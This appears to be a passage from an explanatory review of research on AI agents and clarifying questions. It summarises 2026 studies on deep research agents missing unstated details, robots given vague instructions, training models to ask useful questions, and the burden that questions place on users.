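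An open question can reveal something the agent never considered, because the user's answer isn't limited to the agent's list. "Is there anything I should know before I delete these?" might well prompt the user to mention the outage. A developer could have the agent assign some value to such questions by reserving a little probability for readings it hasn't thought of, at least before actions it can't undo. With the scores above, a reserve of just over 1% would justify the question. But nobody can calculate the right reserve, because it covers whatever the agent has overlooked.

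### What current systems do

Deep research agents search the web at length and write long reports with citations, so a misunderstanding can waste a lot of work. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers who used one of these agents and rephrased their question whenever the report missed the point. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first had lacked, usually the scope of the question, an exact technical term or a preference about the answer.

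They then had a language model remove such details from questions in three existing benchmarks, and scored the agents' reports against the original questions. Removing all the details at once lowered average scores by 26% to 65%. In one example, the model removed the mention of surgery from a question about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery. The resulting report dealt largely with bleeding in the lungs, and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, cited sources supported the agents' claims about as often as they had with the original questions, so a reader would see a well-sourced report with little sign that it had answered a different question.

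Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. These are the percentages for the questions with everything removed.

| Agent | Benchmark | Unaware | Assumed | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 87.2 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
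| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 74.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 92.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

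Unawareness is the most common response in every row but one. Blaming the agents for not asking is a little unfair, because their instructions didn't mention that a query might be incomplete, and DR Tulu can't take a follow-up message. Still, asking was the only reliable way to find out about the tonsil surgery, which nobody could have guessed from the question.

Stating an assumption didn't obviously help. In three of the four kinds of stripped question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from unaware agents. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which seems likely. The scores also cover only the first report, so they don't reflect the benefit of a stated assumption that would have let the user spot the mistake in the opening paragraph.

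The robots in Xu and Wu (2026), *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, could not ask questions. Fifty people watched recordings of 15 household tasks and wrote the instruction they would give another person. Their instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one step and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more. They left more to the listener in the longer tasks, and the share of objects, actions and destinations they named explicitly fell from 0.89 to 0.27. For example, they would write "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" instead of listing a mug and a bowl.

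Three robot control models then attempted 120 simulated tasks with different versions of the instructions. The best model succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction spelled out everything. The table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell when one thing changed. The figures for combined steps come from the about 50 tasks where steps could be combined.

| Change to the instruction | Loss in success |
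|---|---|
| Objects and places described instead of named | 2.8 |
| Desired result given instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Several steps grouped under one verb | 7.6 |
| Several steps summed up as a set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| Objects and destinations left out | 11.1 |
| Only a wish given ("I want to clear the table") | 15.2 |

These losses give a rough guide to which questions are worth asking. A robot that can see one banana gains little by asking which yellow fruit the user means, but may gain a lot by asking where to put it. However, asking questions would not have prevented most of the failures, since the robot failed 62% of the time even with complete instructions.

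People also leave things out when they ask about pictures. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with an image on Korean websites, such as "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" They had a language model rewrite each question to include what the asker had left out, and people checked the results. Rewriting raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6% and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Searching the web with the original question raised GPT-5's score only to about 55.6%, presumably because it is hard to search for something, such as a game, without knowing its name.

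Those models are more than a year old, and the comparison probably overstates the effect of what users left out. The rewritten dragon question names the game and the character who gives the quest, so the model has less to recognise in the picture. But the asker surely knew which game they were playing and could easily have named it.

An assistant that listens all the time must also consider the possibility that nobody has asked it for anything. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni Demand Understanding*, tested 14 models on recorded scenes, some of which contained speech that only sounded like a request. Eleven models mistook more than half of those scenes for real requests. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, did so 40.6% of the time. When there was a real request, it recovered 82.9% of the important details the user had spoken aloud, but 44.7% of those it had to gather from the surroundings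 or the earlier conversation.

### An answer for each reading

When there are few readings and answers take little work to produce, a system can answer under each reading and let the user pick. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small language model, Qwen3 4B, to do this. The prompt asks for up to five readings with an answer to each. Training rewarded the model for the share of valid answers it covered on ambiguous requests, and for the share of its answers that were right on clear ones. The training data needed only the valid answers, not written-out readings.

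One test set contained questions about a passage of text, and the other contained requests to search a database. "Covered" below is the percentage of ambiguous requests for which the model gave every valid answer. "Correct" is the percentage of its answers to clear requests that were right.

| Method | Passages: covered | Passages: correct | Databases: covered | Databases: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
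| Same model, prompted only | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Same model, trained on example answers | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Same model, trained with the rewards | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, prompted only | – | – | 16.0 | 53.8 |

The gain in coverage is large, and on databases it comes without reducing accuracy on clear requests. On passages, though, most of the model's answers to clear questions were superfluous or wrong. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical work, listing too many readings is better than silently committing to one. That is reasonable when someone will read the answers, but it doesn't help an agent that has to delete files, because the agent can't both delete and keep the same files.

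Sampling the untrained model repeatedly did not work as well as the training. Ten separate answers raised coverage on passages from 10.6% to 18.7% and left it at zero on databases, because the model kept giving the same reading.

A list of readings is useful only if the user can tell the entries apart. One request, to show horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, left it unclear whether the budget applied to the horror films. The trained model filled all five entries on its list, each with a database query and a description. Two of the queries applied the budget only to thrillers, but this limit was missing from their descriptions. A user who chose by the descriptions could easily have got the wrong films. The descriptions were generally better than this, and human judges found that more than 90% of them matched their answers.

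The limit of five did no harm in these tests, where no request had more than four valid answers. In another set of questions the researchers tried, about 7% had more than five readings and one had 41. For practical use, they suggest that the system offer its readings as a multiple-choice question and also let the user type something else.

The best version of asking an open question covered 63.4% of the database requests, compared with 74.1% for the paper's own method, the list. But this measures whether a system can recover every reading, and a real user wants only one. The asking method also relied on a language model to play the user, and that model sometimes failed to give one of the replies it should have.

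### Learning which questions to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to ask good questions when it can ask only a few. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request for a picture. Qwen3 8B then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description and wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

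When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained model recovered 27.7%. With no questions allowed, they recovered 13.6% and 14.8%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it had to use all its questions.

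The researchers then tried both models on 76 people, who could see a photograph and wanted the assistant to reproduce it. Each person could stop answering at any time.

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken, in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

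People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, although each question was about 21 words longer and took more words to answer. Part of the reduction may come from combining several questions into one. The only baseline was the same model without training, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with a stronger model or with advising people to write a longer request.

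REVOIR needs no training. On a test of household planning, where each simulated user had particular preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR, so more questions don't guarantee a better result. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason for longer. Longer reasoning may lead a model to settle on one reading, though the cause isn't clear.

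### The burden on the user

People often delegate a task to avoid thinking about it. A user who asks for an export button and gets six questions about date formats and closed accounts may reasonably feel that the agent has handed the job back. There are also questions the user can't answer. Someone who asks what other state ruled Silesia but hasn't read the passage the system is using can't be expected to specify that they mean the 14th century.

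A question can also mislead. If the agent asks "Older than 30 days, or older than 90?", the user may assume that it has already checked for anything important and reply "30 days". The agent may then take the user's silence about the outage as confirmation that there is nothing to keep, even though the user was only answering a question about age. Here the agent would have done better to delete only the logs over 90 days old without asking.

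One reply is that a misunderstanding often makes work for the user anyway. Somebody who discovers on page eight that a report is about the wrong kind of bleeding has to work out what went wrong, rewrite the question and wait for a second report. Answering one question at the start would have been much less trouble.

Developers can also stop agents from asking users for information the agents could find themselves. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, a 2026 paper on customer-service agents, separates questions for the user from checks that the agent can make with its tools. The paper's prompt for the model that writes the questions allows one short question about what the user wants, and none about "data retrievable from tools". An agent that followed this rule could check whether the folder contains logs from an outage, and ask about them only if it does.

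The rule for valuing questions already includes a penalty for asking them, and REVOIR lets each user set that penalty. Anyone who hates questions can raise it and accept more mistakes. But irritation is hard to quantify, and the tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. The study with 76 people measured words and seconds, not how demanding the conversation felt. It did show that people have limited patience, since they could answer up to 15 questions per picture but typically stopped after three.

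Whether a question is worth asking also depends on why the detail is missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three situations. The user may not care, so any sensible choice will do and a question wastes their time. They may have something definite in mind that they haven't said, and then a direct question works well. Or they may have no view yet but would form one on seeing the options. The people describing a photograph were nearly always in the second situation, so their results may not carry over to users who are still making up their minds.

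For those users, an example is probably better than a question. A user who has never thought about closed accounts may struggle to answer "Which accounts should the file include?" but can probably say at once whether closed accounts belong if shown a sample of the spreadsheet with a few of them in it.
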